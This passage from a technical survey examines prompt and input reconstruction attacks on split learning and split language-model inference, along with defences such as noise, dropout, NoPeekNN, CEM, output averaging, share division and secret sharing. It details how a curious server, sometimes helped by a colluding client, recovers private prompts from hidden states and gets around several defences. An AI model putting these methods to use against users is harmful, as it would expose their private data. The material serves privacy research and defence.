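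The proof comes with a recovery method called SipIt. Once the attacker knows the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next position, runs each through the model, and accepts the one whose hidden state is within a small distance of the victim's. In the worst case, SipIt has to try the whole vocabulary at every position.

However, a unique answer may still be hard to find. The attacker must be able to run the client model on its own guesses. The theorem guarantees only that different prompts give different outputs, and the difference could be smaller than the rounding error or the noise that a client adds. It also applies to sequences of real tokens, whereas ActInv searches through embeddings that may not correspond to any token.

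In the three-token example, suppose the victim typed "rash" and the search ends at (0.5, 3.5). Its coordinates sum to 4, exactly the victim's output. But the nearest token embedding is (0, 3), so the attacker reads "cough", even though all three tokens have different outputs. A point in embedding space that matches the output perfectly is therefore not enough to guarantee exact recovery, contrary to Fan and Wang's argument that ActInv inherits this guarantee from the theorem.

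In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) first tried an older attack that gives every vocabulary entry an adjustable score at each position. It recovered no tokens from the second layer of Llama 2. Their own attack for deep layers searches over combinations of about 4,000 basis vectors instead of more than 100,000 token scores. On short prompts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.61 at layer 8, 69.13 at layer 16 and 55.97 at the last of the 32 layers. It also recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle of Llama 3, with an F1 of 86.88.

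Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied these failures more closely on the last layer of GPT-2. They had the model's weights and used ten-token prompts. For each position, their attack adjusts an embedding by gradient descent, then tests the nearest tokens in the vocabulary until one reproduces the victim's hidden state. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates.

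Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this improvement to the larger number of candidates. But in a separate test with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, the rate was already about 84%, so the longer search probably explains much of the gain. Ten thousand candidates is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so with that many the attack relies heavily on trial and error.

The same researchers ran SipIt on 100 prompts, and it recovered all of them exactly. It took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for their own most accurate version. The released SipIt program also uses gradients, but it tests a real token after every step and stops as soon as one matches, while their version doesn't test any until the search has finished.

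An attacker can also detect errors without seeing the original prompt, because running a wrong token through the model gives a hidden state that does not match the one the attacker observed. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed reconstructions than for exact ones. Most errors involved common words such as articles and prepositions, while the attack recovered content words almost perfectly. In a patient's message, for example, an attacker might miss "the" but still recover "hepatitis".

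### Yao and Li's negative result

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li (2024) found that an honest-but-curious server usually could not reconstruct text while a client fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT, Llama, Qwen or OpenChat. The server knew the published weights that fine-tuning started from, but not the client's updates. The client kept the embedding layer and, in the main tests, one block. It also ran the last layers, because the labels in text generation are the input tokens shifted by one position, and sharing them would reveal the text.

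They adapted UnSplit, the attack that guesses the client model and the input together. Their version starts from the published weights, alternates between adjusting the embeddings and adjusting the weights, and finally looks up the nearest tokens. These are the percentages of tokens it recovered from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | First training iteration | Second training iteration |
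|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.57% | 0.415% |
| OPT | 43.55% | 2.95% |
| Llama 2 | 36.08% | 0.879% |
| Llama 3 | 19.82% | 0.12% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.72% | 1.17% |

In the first iteration, the client had not yet changed its weights, so the server's copy of them was correct. After one update, the attack failed almost completely. When Yao and Li turned off dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, accuracy in the second iteration returned to over 80% on GPT-2 and over 50% on OPT.

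Text length had a similar effect. The default length was 1,024 tokens. In the second iteration on GPT-2, accuracy was above 80% for texts of up to 128 tokens and below 1% for texts of 256 tokens. Most of the prompts that Fan and Wang used were shorter than the length at which accuracy dropped.

The two papers tested different situations:

| | Fan and Wang | Yao and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Inference, with fixed weights | Fine-tuning, with changing weights |
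| What the server knows of the client model | The current weights | The published weights, but not the updates |
| Attack | Searches for embeddings | Searches for embeddings and weights in turn |
| Client's blocks in the main tests | Five | One |
| Text length | 36 or 112 tokens on average | 1,024 tokens by default |
| Dropout | Normally off | On |

The measurements are therefore consistent, because an attack can succeed when it has the correct weights and fail when it has to estimate them. This may also explain why larger models leaked more in Fan and Wang's tests but less in Yao and Li's, since UnSplit has to estimate more weights when the client model is larger.

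Yao and Li's broader conclusion, that split learning can preserve privacy in fine-tuning, goes beyond their evidence. The client's learning rate was 0.000005, and their optimiser's first update changes a weight by about that amount, so the server's published copy was still almost correct in the second iteration. But the attack adjusted its own copy with a learning rate of 0.001, 200 times as large, which may have moved the weights further from their true values. A server that kept the published weights unchanged might have done much better. This does not explain why the same attack worked in the first iteration, when dropout was apparently also on.

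Yao and Li offer two explanations that also have problems. The first is that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each block, stores averages from training that the server would have to guess. In its usual form, layer normalisation calculates these averages afresh from each input, so none are stored. The second is that neural networks are not bijective, meaning they do not pair every possible input with exactly one possible output, so different inputs can lead to the same hidden states. But a model can fail to be bijective simply because some outputs never occur. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem is that different prompts still have different outputs once the weights are fixed and dropout is off.

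They also exclude attacks that train a decoder, arguing that a server has no text similar to the client's, and that if it did, the client would already have lost its privacy. Later attacks work with much less knowledge than this argument assumes.

### Attacks with queries and no weights

In *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains a decoder on texts paired with their hidden states. One network converts the hidden states into something more like embeddings, and a second, based on the largest version of GPT-2, writes the text. Shu and colleagues describe the attacker as having only the transmitted vectors and some knowledge of the server's model, but it must also be able to run its own texts through the client model to create the training pairs.

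When the client model was part of T5, a model that turns one text into another, the attack scored a ROUGE of 0.563 on PersonaChat, a set of casual conversations, and 0.154 on Wikipedia text. In both cases the decoder had trained on other examples from the same dataset, but the Wikipedia sentences were longer and contained far more names. One reconstruction turned "deep sea or fresh water?" into "water borne or deep sea?", which keeps the topic but changes the question.

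The comparison included Vec2text and GEIA, two attacks that reconstruct a passage from its text embedding, a single vector that represents its meaning. GEIA trains a language model to generate the passage from that vector. Vec2text guesses the passage, computes the guess's embedding, and uses the difference from the target embedding to correct the guess, repeating this several times. Both attacks have only one vector for the whole passage, whereas the server in a split language model receives one per token.

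On PersonaChat, GEIA scored 0.337 and Vec2text scored 0.108. Shu and colleagues appear to have used only Vec2text's initial model, without the repeated corrections, so its score probably understates the full method's performance. They also report cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and reconstructed texts, which is a poor guide here. On Wikipedia, Vec2text had a similarity of 0.83 but a ROUGE of only 0.005, so the reconstructions shared almost no wording with the originals.

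A simpler decoder has since produced better results. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, noticed that a hidden state depends mostly on its own token and only slightly on the earlier ones:

hᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at position i, g(tᵢ) is the part due to the token at that position, and ε is a smaller shift due to the context. In both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, replacing "dog" with "cat" in "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" greatly changed the hidden state at that word after the first block, but barely changed the hidden states at the words after it.

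The attacker can therefore treat each position as a separate classification problem. It queries the client model with its own texts, labels each hidden state with its token, and trains a classifier to predict the token from the hidden state. Because the classifier predicts each token separately, one wrong token does not affect the next, and the length of the prompt does not matter. Luo and colleagues report accuracy above 90% when the attacker's texts resemble the victim's and queries are unlimited.

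The classifier cannot recover a token that was absent from its training data. One trained on Wikipedia text recovered 98% of tokens from Wikipedia prompts at layer 32 of GPT-2, but only 61% from a set of questions and answers, because it had not been trained on about a quarter of the tokens there. Luo and colleagues raised accuracy above 90% by placing each missing token at the end of a random sequence and querying the model with that sequence. The attacker therefore needs the vocabulary but not text similar to the victim's. This weakens Yao and Li's reason for excluding decoders.

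A further version of the attack assumes no texts and few queries. The smallest budget is one query token per vocabulary entry, or about 50 prompts of 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, which would fit within the limit of 100 queries a day considered earlier. The attack labels the hidden states that have the most certain nearest matches, trains a classifier on them, and uses another language model to fill the gaps. Accuracy was typically above 50%. Nearest matches alone were right 77% of the time at layer 2 of GPT-2 but only 11% at layer 30, so depth protects a client more when queries are scarce.

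Dong and colleagues treat the task as translation from hidden states into text. Their decoder, trained on pairs of texts and hidden states obtained through queries, reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. It needs training texts similar to the victim's because it learns which sentences are likely as well as which tokens match the hidden states. Luo and colleagues' classifier has the highest published scores of these query-based attacks, although the papers used different models and prompts.

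The classifier did much worse in Fan and Wang's own test, scoring 43.08 on Qwen3-8B with five client blocks, compared with 99.52 for ActInv. The amount of training data may be one reason. Luo and colleagues found that 200 examples per token were enough, or about 26 million tokens of queries for a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's. A classifier trained on far fewer would miss many tokens.

### Recovering the prompt from the reply

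Some attacks recover the prompt from the model's reply, without using hidden states. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model spread across several computers, the last of which receives the generated text but not the user's prompt. The attacker trains an encoder to convert the reply into a form from which the same language model can generate the prompt. The attacker sees only text from the victim but has full access to the model's weights.

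Across eight datasets of user prompts, an earlier attack called Output2prompt recovered 3.99% of prompts exactly. The new attack scored an average of 4.77 BLEU points higher than earlier ones, on a 100-point scale. Prompts are much harder to recover from replies than from hidden states because many prompts can lead to the same reply. For example, "Paris" could answer a question about the capital of France or about where someone spent their honeymoon.

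### When a language-model server needs an accomplice

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the server does not need a colluding client. It already runs the later blocks, so it usually knows which model they belong to and can download the earlier ones. If the client uses the published weights unchanged, the server can run ActInv or SipIt immediately. Ye and colleagues argue that most systems that spread a language model over many computers use open models, because a company using a private model would have to reveal the weights to the participants.

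If one company owns the whole model and gives the first blocks to its users, the server already has the weights of those blocks. A colluding client matters when the clients have changed or built those blocks themselves. For example, several hospitals could fine-tune the first blocks of a medical model together and keep the new weights from the server. A colluding hospital could then give the server its copy, making the server a white-box attacker.

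If the accomplice cannot read the weights, it can still run texts through its client model and send the server the hidden states. The server can use these to train Luo and colleagues' classifier. In Dong and colleagues' method, the attacker instead compares the hidden states with those of known open models to identify which one the clients started from, then trains a copy of that model to reproduce the queried hidden states. It can then run a white-box search on the copy.

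The attackers can also use queries to run SipIt's basic check without gradients. They feed the tokens recovered so far, plus one candidate, into the accomplice's client model and compare the last hidden state with the victim's. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes up to 12.8 million queries. At 100 queries a day, that would take about 350 years, but an accomplice with its own copy of the model has no daily limit. The attackers could test the classifier's best guesses first, so that most positions would need only a few queries.

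This check requires the accomplice and victim to have the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. If each hospital had trained its own first blocks, as in the scheme of Pham and colleagues, even the right token might not reproduce the victim's hidden state closely enough. A classifier could still partly transfer, because it only has to find the most likely token.

In some systems, the server can supply the queries itself. Luo and colleagues modelled their attacker on Petals, a system in which volunteers run different parts of a large language model on their own computers. A participant can host both a client part and a server part, so it can send its own texts through the client part, record the hidden states that arrive at the server part, and train a classifier to recover other users' prompts.

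## Defences when an attacker can copy the client model

A colluding client normally runs the same defence as the victim, so it can give the server both a copy of the client model and knowledge of how the defence works. Suppose every hospital adds random noise to v before sending it. Hospital A can run its own scans through f1, add the same kind of noise, and help the server train a decoder on the noisy outputs, so that the decoder learns to account for the noise.

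A defence against this pair has to rely on something Hospital A lacks, such as the random numbers Hospital B drew, a key only B holds, or detail that B's output no longer contains. It cannot rely on keeping the method secret. Researchers have tested many defences only against weaker attackers.

### Two studies of noise on MNIST

He et al. and Titcombe et al. both added Laplacian noise to the outputs of small MNIST classifiers but reached different conclusions. Laplacian noise follows a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale, b, sets how far values typically fall from zero, and the standard deviation is b√2.

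He and colleagues had to keep the noise scale b below 0.5 to keep accuracy above 95%. They rejected noise as a defence because the attacker's reconstructions at that level still had an SSIM above 0.4 and a PSNR above 8.5 dB. Titcombe and colleagues found that noise of scale 1.0 completely destroyed the reconstructions. Noise of scale 0.5 hid some features but left the broad structure of the digits. They judged this trade-off acceptable because a classifier trained with noise at this scale was 98.24% accurate.

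The two studies used different attacks and measures. He and colleagues ran the white-box search after the second convolutional layer and scored the results, while Titcombe and colleagues trained a decoder and judged its pictures by eye. The scores are ambiguous because an SSIM of 0.4 passes He and colleagues' threshold for a good reconstruction but 8.5 dB does not. The visual judgement is also imprecise. In their appendix, Titcombe and colleagues put the level that destroys reconstructions at about 0.5, not 1.0.

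Much of the difference in accuracy comes from whether the classifier was trained with the noise. He and colleagues apparently added it only after training. The 98.24% comes from a classifier trained with the noise, which let both parts of the network adapt. But the pictures seem to show classifiers with noise added after training, so the high accuracy and the partly legible digits at 0.5 probably belong to different models.

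Noise may also protect less if the client model adapts to it during training. With the two-number client model, f1(a, b) = (2a + b, a + b), noise might change the victim's output from (7, 4) to (7.5, 3.5), and the accomplice's formula would then return (4, −0.5) instead of (3, 1). The client model can easily keep predictions accurate by learning to send larger numbers. If it sends (20a + 10b, 10a + 10b), the same noise changes (70, 40) to (70.5, 39.5), and a matching decoder returns (3.1, 0.85). A noise scale is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the outputs, which neither paper reports.

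He et al. define b as the scale of the Laplacian noise in their list of symbols, but as its standard deviation in a figure. Laplacian noise with a scale of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the two papers may use the same number for different amounts of noise.

Neither study settles what a colluding pair could do. The white-box search tried to match the noisy output, including the noise, which is a poor strategy for an attacker who knows about the noise. Titcombe and colleagues do not say whether they trained their decoder on noisy outputs, as a colluding pair would.

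He et al. also tried adding noise to the image. The same amount of noise degraded reconstructions more on the image than on v, but for a given quality of reconstruction, noise on the image reduced accuracy more. Gaussian noise did about as well as Laplacian noise.

### Averaging repeated outputs

The client in Titcombe and colleagues' defence draws new noise each time it uses the model. If the victim sends the same scan n times, the server receives v + e₁, v + e₂ and so on, where each e is a separate draw. Their average is

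v + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n draws, each with standard deviation s, has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The noise in the average therefore has standard deviation s/√n.

Laplacian noise of scale 1.0 has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging 100 outputs reduces this to 0.14, the same as in a single output with noise of scale 0.1. Titcombe and colleagues could reconstruct the digits almost completely at that scale. With noise of scale 0.5, averaging 25 outputs would be enough to reduce the standard deviation to 0.14.

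Repeated inputs are common. A hospital may resend a scan after a lost connection, and a fixed camera sends many frames of nearly the same scene. The server can average the noisy outputs by itself if it can tell which ones come from the same or similar inputs. The accomplice's decoder can then invert the average almost as if the client had added no noise.

A client could prevent this by generating the noise from the scan and a secret key. The same scan would then always receive the same noise, so the server would learn nothing from repeats. This would not help the camera, because its frames differ slightly and each would receive new noise.

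A single output can also be redundant. The first layer of He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network outputs 64 numbers for every three colour values in the image. A decoder can combine these overlapping measurements, so noise should protect such an output less than it would a compact one.

### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what noisy outputs can reveal, whatever the attacker knows. Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026), in *Guarding the Middle*, give the standard definition, which compares datasets that differ in one record. When one client sends one output, the comparison is between any two inputs, x and x′. For every set S of possible outputs,

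P(output in S, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given x′)

The number ε is the privacy budget. If ε is 0.1, changing the input can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. If ε is 1, the change can multiply the probability by at most 2.7. A copy of f1 does not help the attacker get around this limit, because the limit applies to the outputs.

The budget for Laplacian noise follows from the shape of its distribution, in which the probability density at a distance t from zero is proportional to e^(−t/b). If two inputs produce values that differ by D, the noise can make a given result at most e^(D/b) times as likely for one input as for the other. These factors multiply across all the numbers the client sends, so the differences add up in the exponent:

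ε = (largest total difference between two outputs) / b

OpenMined's MNIST client sends 500 numbers. If it limited each one to between 0 and 1 and added noise of scale 1, two outputs could differ by up to 500 in total, and ε would be 500. The factor e^500 is about 10²¹⁷. This privacy guarantee would be practically meaningless, because it would allow a server that initially gave a particular scan a one-in-a-billion chance to become practically certain of it. If the client didn't limit the size of its numbers, ε would not be finite.

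A privacy budget describes the worst case over all pairs of inputs, so a huge budget does not prove that an attack will succeed. Noise can spoil real reconstructions even when the budget is too large to give a useful guarantee. But the only evidence for the defence is then that particular attacks have failed, and a better decoder could succeed.

Adding enough noise to reach a small privacy budget lowers accuracy. Titcombe and colleagues cite earlier work on heart recordings in which accuracy fell from 98.9% to roughly 90% at ε = 10. Even that budget allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Releasing more outputs from the same scan weakens the guarantee further, because their factors multiply. If each output gets new noise, n outputs have a total budget of nε.

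### Dropout

After rejecting noise, He and colleagues proposed dropout. The client sets each number in v to zero with probability r and sends the rest unchanged. A network usually has some redundancy, so it can often classify an image correctly with many values missing.

Dropout's results looked much better than those for noise. On MNIST, it reduced the SSIM of reconstructions to below 0.25 while accuracy stayed above 95%. On CIFAR-10, it reached the same SSIM and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8%. When the MNIST network was split after its second convolutional layer, reconstructions contained no useful information once the dropout rate r reached 0.6. The necessary rate depended on the split point, falling from 0.9 after the first activation step to 0.2 after the second pooling layer.

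He et al. ran these tests against the white-box search, which treats every zero as a real output. Suppose the two-number client model also sends a third number, a + 2b, so that the input (3, 1) produces (7, 4, 5). Dropout sets the second number to zero, and the server receives (7, 0, 5). A search that tries to match all three numbers settles at about (2.6, 0.6). An attacker who ignores the zero solves 2a + b = 7 and a + 2b = 5 and recovers the exact input, (3, 1).

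In a real network, activation functions already produce many zeros, so the attacker cannot tell which ones dropout added. But all the other values are exact, and the attacker can ignore every zero in the search, though this loses some information. A colluding pair could instead apply dropout to the accomplice's outputs and train a decoder to fill in the missing values. The redundancy that helps the classifier cope with missing values would also help the decoder.

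Repeated outputs weaken dropout as a defence even more than they weaken noise. If the client chooses new values to drop each time, the probability that a given value is missing from all n outputs is rⁿ. With r at 0.6 and ten outputs, this is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The server would recover more than 99% of the values exactly, whereas averaging ten noisy outputs would reduce the noise only to about a third of its original level.

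### Reducing the correlation between input and output

NoPeekNN, a defence by Vepakomma and colleagues, changes how the client model trains instead of altering its finished outputs. The client model trains to reduce

α · distance correlation(x, v) + classification error

The server model trains on the classification error alone. The weight α sets how much the client values a low correlation.

To calculate the distance correlation, the client measures the distance between every pair of inputs in a batch, and between every pair of their outputs. It then calculates how closely the two sets of distances rise and fall together. The result is 1 when the outputs preserve the pattern of distances between the inputs, and 0 when outputs and inputs are independent.

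In Titcombe and colleagues' experiments, a NoPeekNN weight of 0.1 gave a distance correlation of 0.472 and an accuracy of 98.04%. A weight of 0.5 reduced the correlation to 0.368 and the accuracy to 97.90%. Classifiers trained with noise but without NoPeekNN had correlations of about 0.80. The researchers do not give a figure for a classifier with neither defence. At a weight of 0.5, adding training noise of 0.5 raised the correlation to 0.437, and they suggest that noise may partly counteract NoPeekNN.

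As the NoPeekNN weight increased, the reconstructions remained coherent but became more generic, so that a slanted 1, 3 or 5 appeared upright. Titcombe and colleagues recommend NoPeekNN when the class must stay secret, as in detecting a disease, and noise when the individual matters, as in face recognition. Their pictures suggest that NoPeekNN is better suited to protecting the individual, because it removed individual detail but left the class easy to read.

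A low distance correlation also does not stop an attacker who has matched pairs of inputs and outputs. Suppose a client model turns the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 2, 4, 1 and 3. The distance correlation falls from 1 to 0.62, but every output still identifies its input. A colluding client can run all four inputs through its copy of the model and record the outputs. NoPeekNN protects against a colluding server and client only if it makes the client model discard detail about the input, which cannot be determined from the correlation alone.

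### Training for a minimum reconstruction error

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, work from the conditional entropy H(x | v), the uncertainty that v leaves about the input. They prove that every attacker's mean squared error satisfies

error ≥ (1 / 2πe) · exp(2H(x | v) / d)

Here d is the number of values in the input, and the entropy uses natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2.

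The proof starts from the lowest possible squared error, which is the variance of the inputs that fit v. For a given variance, a Gaussian distribution has the highest possible entropy, which for a single number with variance s² is ½ ln(2πes²). The entropy therefore sets a minimum variance. For example, if the remaining entropy is ½ ln(2πe · 0.04) per pixel, no attacker can have a mean squared error below 0.04, so the typical pixel error is at least 20%.

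The bound applies to attacks that use decoders or image generators, even when a colluding pair has the weights and unlimited scans. But it is an average over all inputs, so an attacker may reconstruct some scans much more accurately. It also covers only one output per input, and repeated outputs with new noise would leave less uncertainty about the input.

The theorem shows that more conditional entropy raises the minimum error, but Xia and colleagues cannot calculate that minimum for a particular network. Nobody can calculate the total entropy H(x) of all real images, so they substitute a constant and report only relative values.

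Their training method, conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), adds Gaussian noise to v and sorts the outputs into clusters. It then penalises variation within each cluster relative to the noise. For a single number, the main part of the penalty is

½ · ln((c + s²) / s²)

where c is the variance within the cluster and s² is the variance of the noise. If c is 99 times the noise variance, the penalty is ½ ln 100, or 2.30. If training reduces c to three times the noise variance, the penalty falls to 0.69. The noise then hides more of the differences within the cluster, while the classification error keeps the clusters apart. The calculation assumes that the outputs in each cluster follow a Gaussian distribution, which is only approximately true of a real network.

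Xia and colleagues added CEM to several existing defences. Their attacker trained a decoder with full access to the client model and its training images, at least as much as most accomplices could provide. The client ran two convolutional layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and every defended version also had a bottleneck, a narrow layer that limits how many numbers the client sends. These are the results on new images:

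| Defence | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Accuracy with CEM | Mean squared error with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 0.0014 | – | – |
| Bottleneck only | 90.87% | 0.0041 | 90.69% | 0.0058 |
| Lower distance correlation | 89.52% | 0.0082 | 89.80% | 0.0093 |
| Dropout | 87.75% | 0.0104 | 87.53% | 0.0134 |
| Noise and lower distance correlation | 87.19% | 0.0159 | 87.08% | 0.0174 |
| Practice attacker (PATROL) | 89.58% | 0.0293 | 89.67% | 0.0335 |
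| Practice attacker and noise | 87.78% | 0.0336 | 87.62% | 0.0355 |

One defence trains the client model alongside a decoder that simulates the attacker. The model learns to produce outputs from which the decoder reconstructs the inputs poorly. PATROL also removes less useful connections, so the client can run extra layers without extra computation.

Dropout looks much weaker here than in He and colleagues' tests. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.0104 means a typical pixel is off by only 10%. Accuracy also fell by about four percentage points. The networks differ, but the result fits the expectation that a decoder trained on outputs with dropout can compensate for missing values.

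CEM increased the error for every defence in the table. The increase was small for the strongest defence, which combines the practice attacker with noise: its typical pixel error rose from 18.3% to 18.8%. Averaged over the defences and two kinds of attack, the mean squared error on new images rose by 12.9% on CIFAR-10, 17.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 40.1% on the faces in FaceScrub. Because these are squared errors, a 12.9% increase means the typical pixel error grew by only about 6%.

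The claim that CEM does not reduce accuracy rests on comparing each defence with and without CEM. With the strongest combination on FaceScrub, the network identified 80.33% of faces correctly, compared with 86.69% with no defence. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole defence would have to consider the full loss of 6.36 percentage points.

### Averaging the outputs of several clients

KD-UFSL, the defence in *Guarding the Middle*, hides each client's output among those of others. During training, each client adds Gaussian noise to its images before running the client model. A server then puts the clients into groups of at least k and replaces each client's output with its group's average. Zaland and colleagues used groups of three in their main experiments.

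Zaland and colleagues tested the defence against a curious server that had images similar to the clients' and a decoder trained for the client model. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.949 to 0.547 and raised the mean squared error from 0.007 to 0.086. But with a small convolutional network on photographs of house numbers, the attacker's reconstructions improved slightly, with the SSIM rising from 0.111 to 0.161 and the error falling from 0.289 to 0.277. They report that the finished network lost about 2% to 2.5% in accuracy.

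They do not consider collusion, but averaging is easy to undo if enough clients help the server. Suppose the victim's output is (7, 4) and the other two clients in its group produced (5, 3) and (3, 2). The server model receives their average, (5, 3). If both of the others collude, they can multiply the average by three and subtract their own outputs:

3 · (5, 3) − (5, 3) − (3, 2) = (7, 4)

If one client in a group of three colludes with the server, the two can recover only the sum of the other two clients' outputs. The colluding client still has a copy of the client model, because the system regularly merges the clients' weights and sends them back. Isolating one client's output in a larger group would take more colluding clients, though increasing the group size, k, made little difference in most of Zaland and colleagues' tests.

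A second server sees each client's output before averaging them. The defence therefore also assumes that this server does not pass the individual outputs to the server trying to reconstruct the images. Averaging is of little use after training, because a hospital that needs a finding for one patient cannot have that scan's output averaged with two others.

### Dividing the output among servers

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents PrivDFS, in which no server receives the client's whole output. The client runs one convolutional layer and converts the result into several shares, one for each server. To make the shares, it blurs local detail, mixes the channels (the separate grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces), adds noise and reorders the channels. It then cuts the grids into patches, rearranges them and distributes them among the shares with a little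 overlap. Each server processes its share with its own network, and the client combines their results into a prediction.

The threat model assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the servers and that the servers do not collude. The attacker can query the client model, so the tests already cover one server working with a client that uses the same method of division. Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on queried pairs to reconstruct images from the shares:

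| What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 PSNR | CIFAR-10 SSIM | CelebA SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided output | 96.79% | 23.01 dB | 0.952 | 0.840 |
| One share of three | 92.53% | 13.75 dB | 0.432 | 0.129 |
| Three shares of six | 92.43% | 13.83 dB | 0.436 | 0.134 |

In these tests, the attacker's images came from a different collection than the victim's. When they came from the same collection, the SSIM for CIFAR-10 rose to 0.472. A version of PrivDFS trained against a diffusion attacker reduced the SSIM to 0.268, with almost no further loss of accuracy.

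A deeper split would require about 70 times as much client computation as PrivDFS to give similar privacy on CIFAR-10. But PrivDFS reduced accuracy by more than four percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claim of almost no loss.

Rearranging the patches provided most of the protection and caused most of the accuracy loss. Without that step, the SSIM rose to 0.909 and accuracy recovered to 96.37%. Removing any other step changed the SSIM by less than 0.07.

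The tests cover collusion by at most half of the servers. If all of them colluded, they would have everything the client sent. Reordering the channels, mixing them reversibly and moving patches around discard no information, so only the blurring and the noise would still limit the reconstruction.

These servers would still need to imitate the client model if no client helped them, just as a server acting alone does. A colluding client would let them create complete sets of shares for known images and train a decoder on them. The decoder's reconstructions would probably be much closer to those from the undivided output than to those from a single share.

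Liu and colleagues also describe PrivDFS-KD, a version that gives different clients different ways of dividing the output. A secret key determines how a client mixes and orders channels and rearranges patches. This is aimed at a colluding client, because a decoder trained with Hospital A's key should fail on Hospital B's shares, much as it can when clients have separate weights.

With an unrestricted supply of training images, an attacker who knew the victim's key reached a PSNR of 20.3 dB and an SSIM of 0.77. A decoder applied without the right key reached only 10.6 dB and 0.19. Much of the security therefore depended on the key, and dividing the output gave limited protection against an attacker who had the key and enough data.

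Adding keys also lowers accuracy, because one set of server models has to handle every version. With ResNet-18 on the servers, accuracy fell from 91.11% with two keys to 85.02% with 16. A system with 16 keys and 100 hospitals would have about six hospitals for each key, so a colluding hospital might have the same key as its victim. Several accomplices with different keys could train a decoder for each key and try them all on the victim's shares.

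As with separate client weights, the attacker without the key did not adapt its decoder to the victim's outputs, so the SSIM of 0.19 may overstate the protection.

### Choosing server networks in secret

*Ensembler* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps secret which of the server's results the client uses. The client sends one noisy output to the server, which runs ten networks on it and returns ten results. The client combines some of these results, four in the CIFAR-10 tests, and runs the last layer itself.

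Training starts with ten complete networks, each with its own noise so that their weights differ. The client then chooses four of the server networks and trains new first and last layers to work with them. This training penalises the new first layer for producing outputs similar to those of any earlier first layer.

These defences aim to stop the server from building an accurate stand-in for the client model. If the server trains its stand-in through the wrong server networks, the stand-in may classify well but have the wrong first layer. Liu and colleagues tested this with a server that knew the architecture and training images but could not query the client. When they tried each server network separately, the most successful attack on CIFAR-10 reached an SSIM of 0.29, compared with 0.49 for an undefended network. The defence reduced accuracy by 2.13 percentage points.

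These scores come from a weak attack. It reached a PSNR of only 9.86 dB without any defence, while a plain grey picture scores about 12 dB on CIFAR-10. The test is therefore weak evidence about stronger query-free attacks such as SDAR.

Liu and colleagues argue that finding the right selection takes exponential time because the server would have to try every combination. With ten networks, there are only 1,023 combinations. If each attempt took an hour, the server could try them all in about 43 days on one processor, or in a day on 43 processors. Their stronger argument is that the server would not know which stand-in was right, since many would classify images well.

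An accomplice with the same client model removes both obstacles. The server and the accomplice can train a decoder on outputs from the accomplice's copy of the first layer. This training does not involve the server networks, so the secret selection has no effect and the noise is the only remaining protection. Liu and colleagues describe this noise as fixed. If it is the same for every image, the decoder can learn to subtract it.

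Placing the ten networks on separate servers would not solve this problem, because each server would still receive the client's full output, and one server with an accomplice would be enough for the attack. Each hospital could instead make its own selection and train its own first layer, but that would add only the partial protection of separate client weights.

### Secret sharing and encryption

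PrivDFS gives each server a piece that may contain some information about the image. Function secret sharing, a cryptographic method, gives each server numbers that look random by themselves. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) uses it for U-shaped split learning with one client and two servers. The client runs the first layers normally, then adds a random mask to the output. Both servers receive the masked output, and each also receives one part of the function it has to calculate.

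A small example shows how this works. Use only the last digit of every result, so that 7 + 8 becomes 5. The client's output is 7 and the server's part of the network multiplies its input by 3, which should give 1, the last digit of 21. The client chooses the mask 8 and sends both servers p = 5. To get the right answer from the masked number, the servers have to calculate 3(p − 8), which has the same last digit as 3p + 6. The client splits this into two functions:

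- The first server receives 7p + 9 and returns 4, the last digit of 44.
- The second server receives 6p + 7 and returns 7, the last digit of 37.

The client adds 4 and 7 and keeps the last digit, 1, which is the correct answer. Real systems work with much larger numbers and need more complicated keys for activation steps, but the client still recovers the result by adding two shares.

Neither server can work out the original output from what it receives. If the client chooses every mask with equal probability, the number 5 could have come from any output between 0 and 9. Noise of scale 0.5, in contrast, usually leaves an output close to its true value. Averaging repeated outputs does not help a server if the client chooses a new mask each time.

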